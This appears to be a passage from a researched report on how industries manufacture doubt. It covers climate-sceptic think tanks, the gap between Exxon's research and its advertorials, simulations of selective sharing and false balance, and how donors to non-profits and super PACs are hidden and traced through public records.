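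Jacques and colleagues found a link to think tanks for 130 of the books, or 92 per cent. For 62 books the link was the author's affiliation, for five it was the publisher, and for 63 it was both. Americans had written or edited 110 of the books. The total number of books published grew from six in the 1970s to 14 in the 1980s and about five times as many in the 1990s. They connect this growth with the end of the Cold War and the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which made environmental protection a subject for international agreements.

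They also searched the websites of 50 conservative think tanks with an interest in the environment and found sceptical material on 45. The count doesn't show how much sceptical material each think tank published, because one with a single such article in ten years would have counted the same as one that published little else.

The book study had no comparison group, such as books warning about environmental problems or conservative books on education. Authors of policy books often have a post at some institute, so the share would probably have been well above zero in any field. Still, 92 per cent is very high, and these authors often presented themselves as independent analysts standing up to a powerful environmental movement. Readers who saw several of these books might have thought that their authors had reached the same conclusion separately.

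The later *Climate Change Denial Books and Conservative Think Tanks* examined 108 books published up to 2010 that denied human-caused warming. The link with think tanks was again strong, but noticeably weaker among the growing number of self-published books. By then, some people were evidently making the argument without an institute's help. The scepticism had also spread abroad. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, authors outside the United States wrote four in ten of the books published since 2000.

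### Belief before money

Jacques and colleagues linked the books to think tanks but did not trace payments for them, so their findings do not establish a link to oil companies. The sociologist Robert Brulle later traced the funding of the think tanks themselves. The dates of the books also give some support to a rival explanation, that conservatives attacked environmental science because they disliked what governments would do with it.

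All 14 of the sceptical books from the 1980s had ties to think tanks. One was Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), which became a model for later authors who argued that human ingenuity would overcome shortages. Most of these books appeared before the oil and coal industries began their public campaigns on climate. When the Reagan administration tried to weaken environmental rules directly, conservatives learned from the public backlash that it was safer to question whether the problems were serious, a lesson they could have drawn without any outside funding.

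For some sceptics, environmentalism replaced communism as the main threat. Dixie Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington State who wrote sceptical books, agreed with an interviewer in 1992 that the environmental movement might be the next great threat to freedom. Oreskes and Conway explain the Marshall Institute's founders similarly, describing Seitz and his colleagues as Cold War physicists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Oreskes's emphasis on ideology carries some weight because she is one of the oil industry's best-known critics.

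The 1998 planners intended to look for people who already agreed with them. The data centre's tasks would include building relationships with all major scientists "whose research in this field supports our position" and bringing their views to Congress and the media. Any match between the funders' position and the scientists' findings would then be a selection effect, as with the academics whom the tobacco campaign recruited because they were already sceptical.

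But ideology is only part of the explanation. Distrust of government gave conservatives a reason to oppose a carbon tax but not to doubt the temperature record, and they could accept the science and still argue against the tax. Environmental Probe, a Canadian group in the website survey, strongly favoured market solutions but still supported environmental regulation where markets could not give enough protection. Conservatives who attacked the science were often expressing politicised scepticism even if no company paid them, though the risk-profit kind is easier to attribute to the oil companies.

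### What Exxon knew and what it advertised

In 2015, journalists published internal Exxon papers on climate change. The company replied that they had picked out statements unfairly and challenged the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes responded with a 2017 study in which they classified 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from the *New York Times*.

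The main question was whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people. Some early doubt was reasonable, so they did not count doubts about warming in documents published up to 1990, or doubts about human responsibility in documents published up to 1995. The IPCC reached its conclusions on those two points in 1990 and 1995 respectively. The table shows the results for documents that took a position.

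| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged real, human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. One from 1997 called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action", which sums up the tobacco strategy. Another, from 2000, was titled "Unsettled Science" and used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data the graph used, called this "very misleading" because one part of the Atlantic does not represent the whole planet.

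The internal papers were more hesitant than the table suggests. Without the allowance for early doubt, only three of 18 simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 mixed acknowledgement with doubt. A 1982 briefing, for example, stated that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, but its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the average temperature by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. This was a fair summary of the science at the time. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the advertorials reflected only the doubts in that discussion, even after scientists had resolved many of them.

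They also accepted part of Exxon's defence, that it did not hide its research. Its scientists published dozens of papers and took part in the IPCC's work. The charge is that the company told newspaper readers something different. In the tobacco case, by contrast, a judge found that companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil published a formal response in the same journal in 2020, written by its vice president for research, Vijay Swarup. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes his objections. Swarup complained that the study blamed Exxon for advertisements by Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999. He also called the sample tiny, and "cherry-picked" because Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company, had collected it. He cited a review by an academic, Kimberly Neuendorf,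 that criticised the method.

The objection about the two companies has some merit. The internal papers were Exxon's and the advertorials from before the merger were Mobil's, so the gap between 80 and 12 per cent does not by itself show that one company contradicted itself. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) responds by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which described warming of about 1.7 to 3.3°C from a doubling of carbon dioxide and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew the mainstream view well before it ran its advertisements. The merged company was also responsible for some of the advertisements that expressed doubt, including "Unsettled Science".

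More data could settle the complaint about the sample. In *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) searched newspaper archives and assembled 1,448 advertisements, most of them unrelated to the climate. Of those from 1989 to 2004, the period of the original sample, 39 took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and 28 of these (72 per cent) expressed doubt. Over all years, 31 of 61 did (51 per cent). The first sample had therefore somewhat overstated the proportion expressing doubt, but the contrast with the company's research remained large.

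Each side also criticised the other's funding. ExxonMobil pointed out that a Rockefeller charity had supported the 2017 study, which Supran and Oreskes acknowledge. They replied that the company had hired Neuendorf to help it defend lawsuits, and that Swarup had written only that Neuendorf did the review at the company's "request". Neuendorf's review was never peer-reviewed. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so neither is disinterested. None of this shows who was right about the advertisements, but the documents are public, and anyone who distrusts the classification can repeat it.

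### Testing Exxon's forecasts

In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, compared forecasts in the company's documents with what had happened since. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these, usually with outside researchers, and had reported the other four from other sources.

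The researchers first compared the projected and observed rates of warming, using temperatures up to 2019. A good model can fail this test if its emissions inputs are wrong, so they made a second comparison that allowed for this. They calculated how much the temperature rose for each unit of "forcing" (the extra energy that human emissions trap, in watts per square metre), and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed if it matched the observations within the margin of error.

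Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate by these standards. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, which matches the forecasts that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007. Because wide error margins make such a test easier to pass, the researchers also measured how much each projection improved on a forecast of no warming. Exxon's average score was again similar to that of independent models.

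Exxon's managers knew in 1982 that their own scientists agreed with outside ones, though nobody at the company could have known that the forecasts would turn out well. Exxon therefore could not claim that its own research had given it special grounds for doubting the models it criticised in public. It had no secret discovery to hide, since five of the 12 documents were published papers.

### From the science to the solutions

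After 2004 ExxonMobil's advertisements no longer flatly denied human-caused warming, but few readers would have learned from them that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet. Of the 15 advertisements from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. Thirteen used the word "risk" or "risks".

Think tanks moved in a similar direction. Coan and colleagues (2021) trained a computer model to sort the claims that conservative think tanks and sceptical blogs made over about two decades. Attacks on climate science and scientists were common throughout, but challenges to climate policies and renewable energy became more frequent.

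The arguments about cost were not new. A 1989 Exxon strategy memo, which Supran quoted to the Senate committee, recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities", and the 1998 planners thought their side had talked about little else. Industry seems to have had both arguments, doubt about the science and cost, from the start and to have emphasised whichever was more persuasive. As the science grew firmer, that was increasingly the argument about cost.

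The argument that climate policy costs too much is also harder to classify as politicised. Whether a carbon tax is worth its cost depends partly on how much people value future generations, their own incomes and freedom from government, which experiments can't settle. A company that says a policy will cost too much may be exaggerating, but researchers can't check that claim against an internal temperature forecast. Supran and Oreskes concede that technical evidence alone cannot resolve whether global warming is "solvable".

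### The endangerment finding in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration used both kinds of argument again when it tried to end federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. These limits depended on the endangerment finding, the EPA's formal conclusion in 2009 that the gases threaten public health and welfare. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the agency could regulate the gases if it reached such a conclusion.

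In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five researchers known for disputing mainstream climate assessments, including John Christy, Judith Curry and Steven Koonin. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the harm was smaller than most people believed. In a review of over 400 pages, more than 85 climate scientists organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting it. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a separate assessment that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

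The EPA cited a draft of the Energy Department's report when it first proposed to withdraw the finding. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), an account of the lawsuits by a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes the challengers' motion of 29 July. According to the motion, a federal court found that the department's group had violated transparency laws, and the EPA said in its final rule that it did not rely on the report.

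That rule, dated 12 February 2026, rested mainly on a legal argument. The agency now maintained that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, as Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains. It also argued that cutting emissions from American vehicles would be "futile", which is a claim about the solution. Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science.

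These events do not show that oil companies paid for the Energy Department's report, although Chris Wright, the energy secretary who commissioned it, had run a fracking company. The industry may not have wanted the repeal. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, reports that the American Petroleum Institute and other major groups did not fight to have the finding repealed, because without it they might face differing state laws and many lawsuits. Jody Freeman, a former Obama official who teaches at Harvard, told her that industry probably wants "a weak EPA with weak regulation".

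Free-market lawyers did not all support the repeal either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls it a costly, symbolic gesture. It was written by a law professor who once drafted a brief for the Cato Institute arguing that the Clean Air Act did not cover greenhouse gases. He still sympathises with that view, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2007, and he finds the EPA's attempts to get round the ruling "wholly unpersuasive".

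## How can doubt mislead people when no single study is false?

When a risk or a treatment affects people differently, some sound studies of it will point the wrong way by chance. Someone who passes on only those results can leave a careful reader almost certain of a falsehood. An industry can also fund honest scientists whose methods happen to favour its product, or honest research into other causes of the same harm. Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to work out when these strategies succeed, and found that they can produce very large errors. The effects in experiments with real readers have mostly been smaller and less consistent.

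### Passing on only the misleading results

In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised findings that suited the industry and questioned the others. Weatherall and colleagues call this "selective sharing" when the findings come from independent scientists. The effect of this strategy is hard to judge from history alone, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies also gave money to politicians. The researchers therefore built a simulation in which they could add or remove a propagandist while keeping everything else the same.

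In the simulation, scientists compare two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know that the old treatment works half the time, but they don't know whether the new one is better or worse. It is in fact slightly better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it a set number of times. The scientists then share their results with colleagues and revise their beliefs.

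In the simulations, the policymakers do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment. Each listens to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those in which the new treatment succeeded less than half the time. The propagandist cannot change the results or influence the scientists. Even so, in many of the simulations the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

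### A worked example

Suppose a new treatment works for 60 per cent of patients, and the rival hypothesis is that it works for 40 per cent. If each study treats ten patients, about 16.6 per cent of studies will have four successes or fewer. Sixty studies will therefore include about ten that are genuine but misleading, because their results favour the rival hypothesis.

A policymaker starts at even odds and revises them with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A study with exactly four successes out of ten has a probability of 11.1 per cent if the true rate is 60 per cent, and 25.1 per cent if it is 40 per cent. The ratio of these is 0.444, so each such study cuts the odds on the true rate, 60 per cent, by more than half. A study with six successes multiplies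 those odds by 2.25.

The policymaker hears of four studies with six successes from scientists, and ten with four successes from the propagandist:

| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 |
| Four studies with six successes | 2.25 four times, or about 25.6 | 25.6 to 1 |
| Ten studies with four successes | 0.444 ten times, or about 0.0003 | 0.008 to 1 |

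The policymaker ends up about 99 per cent sure that the treatment is worse than the old one. Some of the misleading studies would have had fewer than four successes, so the example, if anything, understates the damage. With all 60 studies, the same method would have given odds of more than a billion billion to one in favour of the truth.

The arithmetic is correct, but the policymaker treats the ten studies as if nobody had selected them. A policymaker who knew that they were the only misleading ones out of 60 would have reached the opposite conclusion. If the treatment worked for only 40 per cent of patients, about 38 of the 60 studies should have had four successes or fewer.

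Larger studies give a propagandist far fewer misleading results to share. Suppose the same 600 patients took part in six studies of 100. Each study would have only about a 1.7 per cent chance of fewer than 50 successes, so the chance of finding even one misleading result would be roughly one in ten. A study with 60 successes would multiply the odds in favour of the truth by about 3,300, and a misleading one with 49 successes would do little to offset that.

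### When selective sharing works best

The simulations showed the same pattern. Policymakers did better when studies were large, when the two treatments differed a lot, and when they listened to more scientists. More scientists in the field did not reliably help, because if a policymaker could follow only a few, the others mainly gave the propagandist more stray results.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists pull policymakers' beliefs towards the truth on average, and the propagandist pulls them away. If the propagandist pulls harder, a long scientific debate moves policymakers further from the truth. Yet earlier simulations had suggested that scientists often benefit from taking longer to agree, because they are then less likely to settle on a mistake.

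An industry can also run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones. In the simulation, the best way to spend a fixed budget was to split it into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients and one patient per study, a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time would produce about 400 failures. Anyone who saw only those failures would think the treatment never worked. But selectively sharing independent research was often more effective, especially in large fields with small studies. It is also cheaper, and critics cannot dismiss the research as industry-funded.

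These findings suggest that selective sharing suited disputes about second-hand smoke better than disputes about smokers' own risk of lung cancer. Smoking raises that risk so much that few sound studies should give misleading results. Second-hand smoke has a smaller effect, so individual studies were more likely to be inconclusive.

### Funding scientists who already agree

Companies can also influence which scientists do the most research. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could sometimes threaten survival. His colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took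 years to find out.

Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and cost far less. Drug companies funded these researchers and arranged for Morganroth to chair the companies' conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Suppressing irregular beats gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers without industry money.

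In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had favoured the same methods before he worked with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without having to corrupt anyone. They call this "industrial selection". This selection effect changes the field itself because the chosen researchers publish more, gain influential posts and train students.

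One simulation ruled out unconscious bias by modelling 20 researchers whom money could not influence. The drug succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for no treatment, but each researcher used a slightly different method, which could make either option look better or worse than it was. A company funded those whose methods favoured the drug by more than three percentage points. The funding let them run more trials, and newcomers tended to copy the most productive researchers.

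Even modest company funding made the group significantly less likely to reach the right answer. The funding had no effect when everyone used the same method, because the company had no reason to fund one researcher over another. Widely differing methods could also mislead the group without any industry money, so a wrong consensus does not by itself show that a company interfered. Public grants could make the problem worse if they went to the most productive researchers, since company money had helped make some of them productive.

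The simulation shows that a field can go wrong in this way, but it doesn't show that the heart researchers were as incorruptible as the simulated ones. Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest existed in the real case, though they don't think these were the main cause.

### Drawing attention to another cause

Research can serve an industry even when it isn't about the industry's product. The tobacco research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose sound work showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. Similarly, the sugar industry funded scientists who already believed that fat caused heart disease, according to Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*. The Harvard researchers among them said the money had made no difference to their work. That may be true, but the money still helped to produce more research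 on fat.

Evidence for one cause can reasonably weaken belief in another. Suppose a disease has two possible causes, either of which is enough to produce it, and each is present in half the population independently of the other. A doctor who sees a patient with the disease should put the chance that the patient has the first cause at two in three. If she then learns that the patient has the second cause, that chance falls to one in two, because the second cause is enough to explain the disease.

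This reasoning works for a single patient when the doctor knows nothing else. It is much weaker against a study that compares smokers with non-smokers who had the same exposure to asbestos, because asbestos cannot explain a difference between the groups. A campaign that mentions asbestos and leaves out such comparisons misleads people even if everything it says about asbestos is correct.

Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2021), in *Manufacturing doubt*, tested messages of this type in five experiments, comparing industry-sponsored messages with independent ones about fossil fuels, smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks. Readers of the industry messages were more likely to be uncertain or falsely sure about the risk, according to *New study assessing how the industry of harmful products engage in misinformation* (2022), a summary by EUCAM, a group that monitors alcohol marketing. The effect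 was larger among people who knew less about the subject. The experiments relied on survey answers, so they do not show how long the confusion lasts or whether it changes anyone's vote.

### What the models leave out

The simulated policymakers believe every result they receive, no matter who sends it, whereas real policymakers can take a sender's interests into account if they know about them.

The policymakers may also count the same study twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as a fair picture of how repetition persuades people. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. The simulation also has no one who pools all the studies in a review, as scientists usually do to deal with stray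 results.

The simulation also leaves out politics. Its policymakers have no donors, voters or tobacco farmers to worry about, whereas a real policymaker might accept that smoking kills and still oppose a tax. The simulation therefore cannot show how much of the delay in regulating tobacco was due to doubt. The researchers acknowledge that modelling alone cannot establish what happened, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for that.

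The simulation fixes the true answer in advance and has the propagandist always promote the false one. But the method would work equally well for a campaigner who forwards only the most alarming studies of a harmless product. Outsiders to a real dispute do not know the answer beforehand, so they have to look at what each side leaves out.

### Balance in the news

Journalists can produce a similar distortion without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the rule to insist on coverage of research that suited the industry.

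Weatherall and colleagues tested the idea by replacing their propagandist with a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random or reported them all. This is because, as in the worked example above, studies that favour the better treatment tend to be more decisive than those that point the other way. In that example, a balanced pair would typically multiply the odds on the truth by about 1.5, compared with about 5 for two studies chosen at random.

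Newspapers were never subject to the doctrine, but many of their reporters followed a similar custom of balance. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They concluded that this custom had contributed to a significant gap between public discussion of global warming and what scientists were saying.

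The paper examines what newspapers printed, so it cannot by itself show what readers came to believe. Inkstain's blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objects that, in repeated surveys, Americans had accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. But people can accept this and still underestimate how much scientists agree. In a 2013 survey, only 42 per cent of American adults believed that most scientists thought global warming was happening.

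A second objection, which is harder to answer, comes from Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008). It accepts that newspapers had a problem with false balance, meaning equal treatment of two sides when the evidence strongly favours one, but points out that Boykoff and Boykoff also referred to general agreement among scientists that "mandatory and immediate action" was needed. Whether governments should act is partly a question of values and costs, so a reporter who quotes both sides on that is not distorting the science.

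### Experiments on perceived agreement

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether balanced quotations change what people think experts believe, even when people are told exactly how the experts divided. In three similar studies, Americans recruited online estimated the overall critical rating of ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the other five. All participants saw how many reviews were positive, mixed or negative, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review, labelled as such.

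The excerpts should have made no difference, since the counts already included those reviews. But people who read them distinguished less clearly between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest came from the study in which participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to pay attention to it. In the first study, the average estimate for good films was only slightly lower with the excerpts (88.4 out of 100) than without them (90.0). The excerpts had a much stronger effect on general impressions. In the third study, people who read them rated the critics' agreement more than one standard deviation lower than people who saw only the counts.

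Another experiment, with a final sample of 393 participants, used real answers from a panel of leading economists. For example, 93 per cent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. Some participants saw only percentages like these, while others also read a comment from each side.

The comments reduced perceived agreement mainly on issues where the economists largely agreed. They also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement on those issues to guide government policy. Both effects were modest. The first accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors did not explain, and one of the three questions in the measure showed no significant effect on its own.

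Koehler studied films and carbon taxes rather than a health scare, and he measured what people thought the experts believed rather than people's own beliefs. Earlier experiments came closer to real disputes but had mixed results. According to his review of them, several studies found that balanced articles about vaccines and autism made readers see more disagreement among experts. In a 2004 experiment, quoting a dissenting scientist had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, although mentioning studies with opposite results did. A 2012 experiment found that conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another. Northwestern University researchers later linked balanced coverage to public doubt about the scientific consensus on climate change (*Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science*, 2022).

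It is less clear whether correcting people's beliefs about how far experts agree changes their own opinions. According to the "gateway belief" theory, people who learn how far scientists agree become more convinced of climate change and more willing to support action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critical reanalysis of one study behind the theory, cites a partial replication in 2017 that found messages about scientific agreement "ineffective at influencing beliefs about climate change".

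Bolsen and Druckman (2016), in *Partisan Group Identity and Belief in Human-Caused Climate Change*, tested a statement of the consensus on a nationally representative US sample. According to the reanalysis, their results as published in 2017 showed no effect on support for climate policies and a backfire among politically sophisticated Republicans. Supporters of the theory reply that competing claims can cancel out a message about consensus, and have tested whether warning people in advance prevents this. Americans were also already divided by party on climate change, so the disappointing results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a newer risk.

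## How is the funding hidden, and how is it traced?

American law lets most charities and campaign groups keep their donors' names private, so a company can usually fund an argument anonymously without breaking the law. It can give through a charity that passes money on, pay dues to a trade association, hire a law firm or set up a company with a meaningless name. Researchers trace the money by comparing the records that different parties have to publish. A private foundation, for example, must name the groups it supports, even though those groups need not name the foundation. It is easier to find links between organisations from these records than to identify the original donor.

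### What non-profits have to publish

Most US non-profits of any size file Form 990, an annual tax return that anyone can read. It lists the group's income and spending, its directors and their pay, its larger grants to other American organisations, and the five outside contractors it paid most, if they received more than $100,000. An attachment, Schedule B, lists donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000 in the year, but most groups can remove the names from the public copy. Private foundations must publish the names of their main donors as well as their grants.

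Until recently, 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations had to give their donors' names to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under a rule that the Treasury completed in May 2020, they report only the amounts. They must still keep the names on record, and the IRS can ask for them. The Treasury argued that the IRS did not need the names to do its work and that collecting them created a risk of leaks. Critics replied that the names could help detect illegal foreign money in politics. Charities, known as 501(c)(3)s, must still give the IRS their donors' names, and most of the American think tanks described in earlier sections are charities.

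In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court limited states' power to collect the names of charities' donors. California had required charities to send its attorney general the same donor list they sent to the IRS. State officials promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. Two conservative non-profits sued, and the court ruled six to three that the requirement violated the First Amendment, partly because the state collected tens of thousands of lists and rarely used them to investigate fraud. The ruling concerned confidential reporting to a state, not the publication of donors' names, and it did not affect the IRS's own collection or the rules on naming election donors.

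Anonymity alone is poor evidence of politicised scepticism, because the case for privacy is older than the disputes over climate or AI. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the civil rights group NAACP, whose members risked violence and dismissal if their names became public. In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund both supported conservative groups challenging California's donor disclosure rule.

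British charities publish annual accounts but rarely have to name their donors, though groups that campaign at elections must report large donations for that purpose. Britain is more open about companies, because its public register names the people who control them. The European Union requires more disclosure from think tanks. A group that wants to meet senior EU officials generally has to join the Transparency Register. Registered groups that do not represent commercial interests must name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget, so a think tank with 12 equal funders would not have to name any of them.

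### DonorsTrust and Brulle's study

A donor-advised fund is an account held at a charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends who should receive the money. The charity then sends the grant under the fund's name. Many people use these funds simply for convenience. DonorsTrust, founded in 1999, serves donors who favour limited government and free enterprise, and it lets them stay anonymous even to the recipients.

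Outsiders can see the grants DonorsTrust makes, which it lists on its Form 990, and the gifts it receives from private foundations, but they usually can't connect the two. If a foundation gives DonorsTrust $1 million and a think tank receives $1 million from DonorsTrust in the same year, it may be the same money or a coincidence. Even a leaked donor list from the think tank might show only "DonorsTrust".

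Robert Brulle used such records in *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) to study what he called the climate change counter-movement. He identified 118 American organisations that had opposed action on climate change and combined their tax returns with data on foundation grants from 2003 to 2010. According to Exel Magazine's *Who's Funding the Climate Change Debate*, his final sample contained 5,299 grants, worth a total of $558 million, from 140 foundations to 91 organisations. Most of the foundation money came from conservative foundations.

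ExxonMobil's foundation and foundations connected with the Koch family, who own an oil and chemicals business, were substantial donors until about 2007, but Brulle found that their traceable gifts then largely disappeared. Over those eight years, DonorsTrust and its sister fund grew from a few per cent of the traceable foundation money to about a quarter. The timing fits the suspicion that some donors began hiding their donations, but it cannot show which donors did so. Exxon or the Kochs could have given less while other people began giving through DonorsTrust.

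Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* notes that the organisations in the study had a combined average income of just over $900 million a year. That figure covers everything the groups did, and the most common mistake about the study is to treat it all as climate spending, as some headlines did when they reported nearly $1 billion a year spent on fighting climate action. The largest recipients of grants, the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation, also work on taxes, defence and education. The $558 million doesn't measure climate spending either, since many foundations give for general support. Nobody knows how much of either sum paid for work on the climate.

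According to Exel Magazine, Brulle could not identify the source of about 75 per cent of the groups' income. Foundation grants come to about $70 million a year, or 8 per cent of the groups' $900 million annual income, so the other 17 per cent would have to come from other known sources, such as investments or sales. The unidentified money does not necessarily come from industry, since it could include gifts from thousands of small donors whom no law obliges a group to name.

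### Campaign groups and trade associations

Donors to a 501(c)(4) can stay anonymous without an intermediary, but the group's tax return can still be revealing. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it* used tax returns to examine the Digital First Project, whose director, Nathan Leamer, now also runs the AI industry group Build American AI. Digital First was not a legal entity. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) set up by an executive at the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory.

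In 2022 American Resolve received $505,000 from undisclosed sources and spent $266,405. It paid $200,405 of this, about 75 per cent, to the consultancy Targeted Victory and nothing to employees. The following year it paid Targeted Victory $344,038, or 86 per cent of its spending. The returns therefore showed that a separately named policy group was largely a channel for paying a consultancy, but not who had provided the money. When Transformer, which publishes its own donors, asked Leamer for a list of American Resolve's, he did not provide one and replied that Transformer itself had funding from supporters of AI safety.

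Tax returns also come late. A group that uses the calendar year can wait until November 2027 to file its return for 2026, a year after the elections it may have tried to influence. Campaign Legal Center (2021), a non-profit that brings campaign finance cases, ran into this problem when it drew up a complaint about the Big Tent Project. The project had registered in Delaware the day after Bernie Sanders won the 2020 New Hampshire Democratic primary and, as a new corporation, had no tax return (Form 990) on record.

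A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which must then report the group as its donor. The group's own donors stay hidden unless it names them. Other super PACs time their activity to delay disclosure, which is currently legal. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, a super PAC called Lead Left did this to avoid naming its funders until after the primaries it was spending on.

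Trade associations conceal less, since their names usually show which industry they represent and many list their members. Their tax returns give total dues but not what each company paid, and nothing shows which member wanted a particular campaign. Associations generally have to tell members what share of their dues pays for lobbying, because companies cannot deduct that share from their taxable income, but neither has to publish the figure. Some large companies publish their dues voluntarily, often after pressure from shareholders. Under the oil industry's 1998 plan for a climate data centre, the centre could have named a trade association as its funder instead of Exxon.

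### Law firms, consultants and shell companies

Companies can pay researchers or campaigners through a law or public relations firm, as tobacco companies did when their lawyers arranged "special projects". The recipient can then truthfully name the firm as the source of the payment. No general public register lists companies' payments to these firms. A firm that lobbies the federal government normally has to register and name its client, but recruiting professors or organising a citizens' group may not count as lobbying. A company's communications with its lawyers are also harder to obtain in a lawsuit, though a court can order the company to hand them over if it used the lawyers to commit fraud.

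Delaware's public register shows when a company was formed and who accepts legal documents for it, but not who owns it. A donor can therefore stay hidden by putting money into a shell company, which exists mainly on paper and then donates in its own name. Using another person or company to disguise a federal campaign donation is illegal. *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Scheme Concealed True Source of Contributions Totaling $625,000* (Campaign Legal Center, 2025) describes a Delaware corporation that was a super PAC's only source of money in the last weeks before the 2024 election. The two shared an address and had started within six weeks of each other. These facts came from public records but did not identify the suspected donor.

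Shell companies can also hide where the money goes. Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged this on 5 May in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about Think Big and American Mission, two super PACs in the AI industry's Leading the Future network. Both had named their donors, but the complaint concerns the firms they paid.

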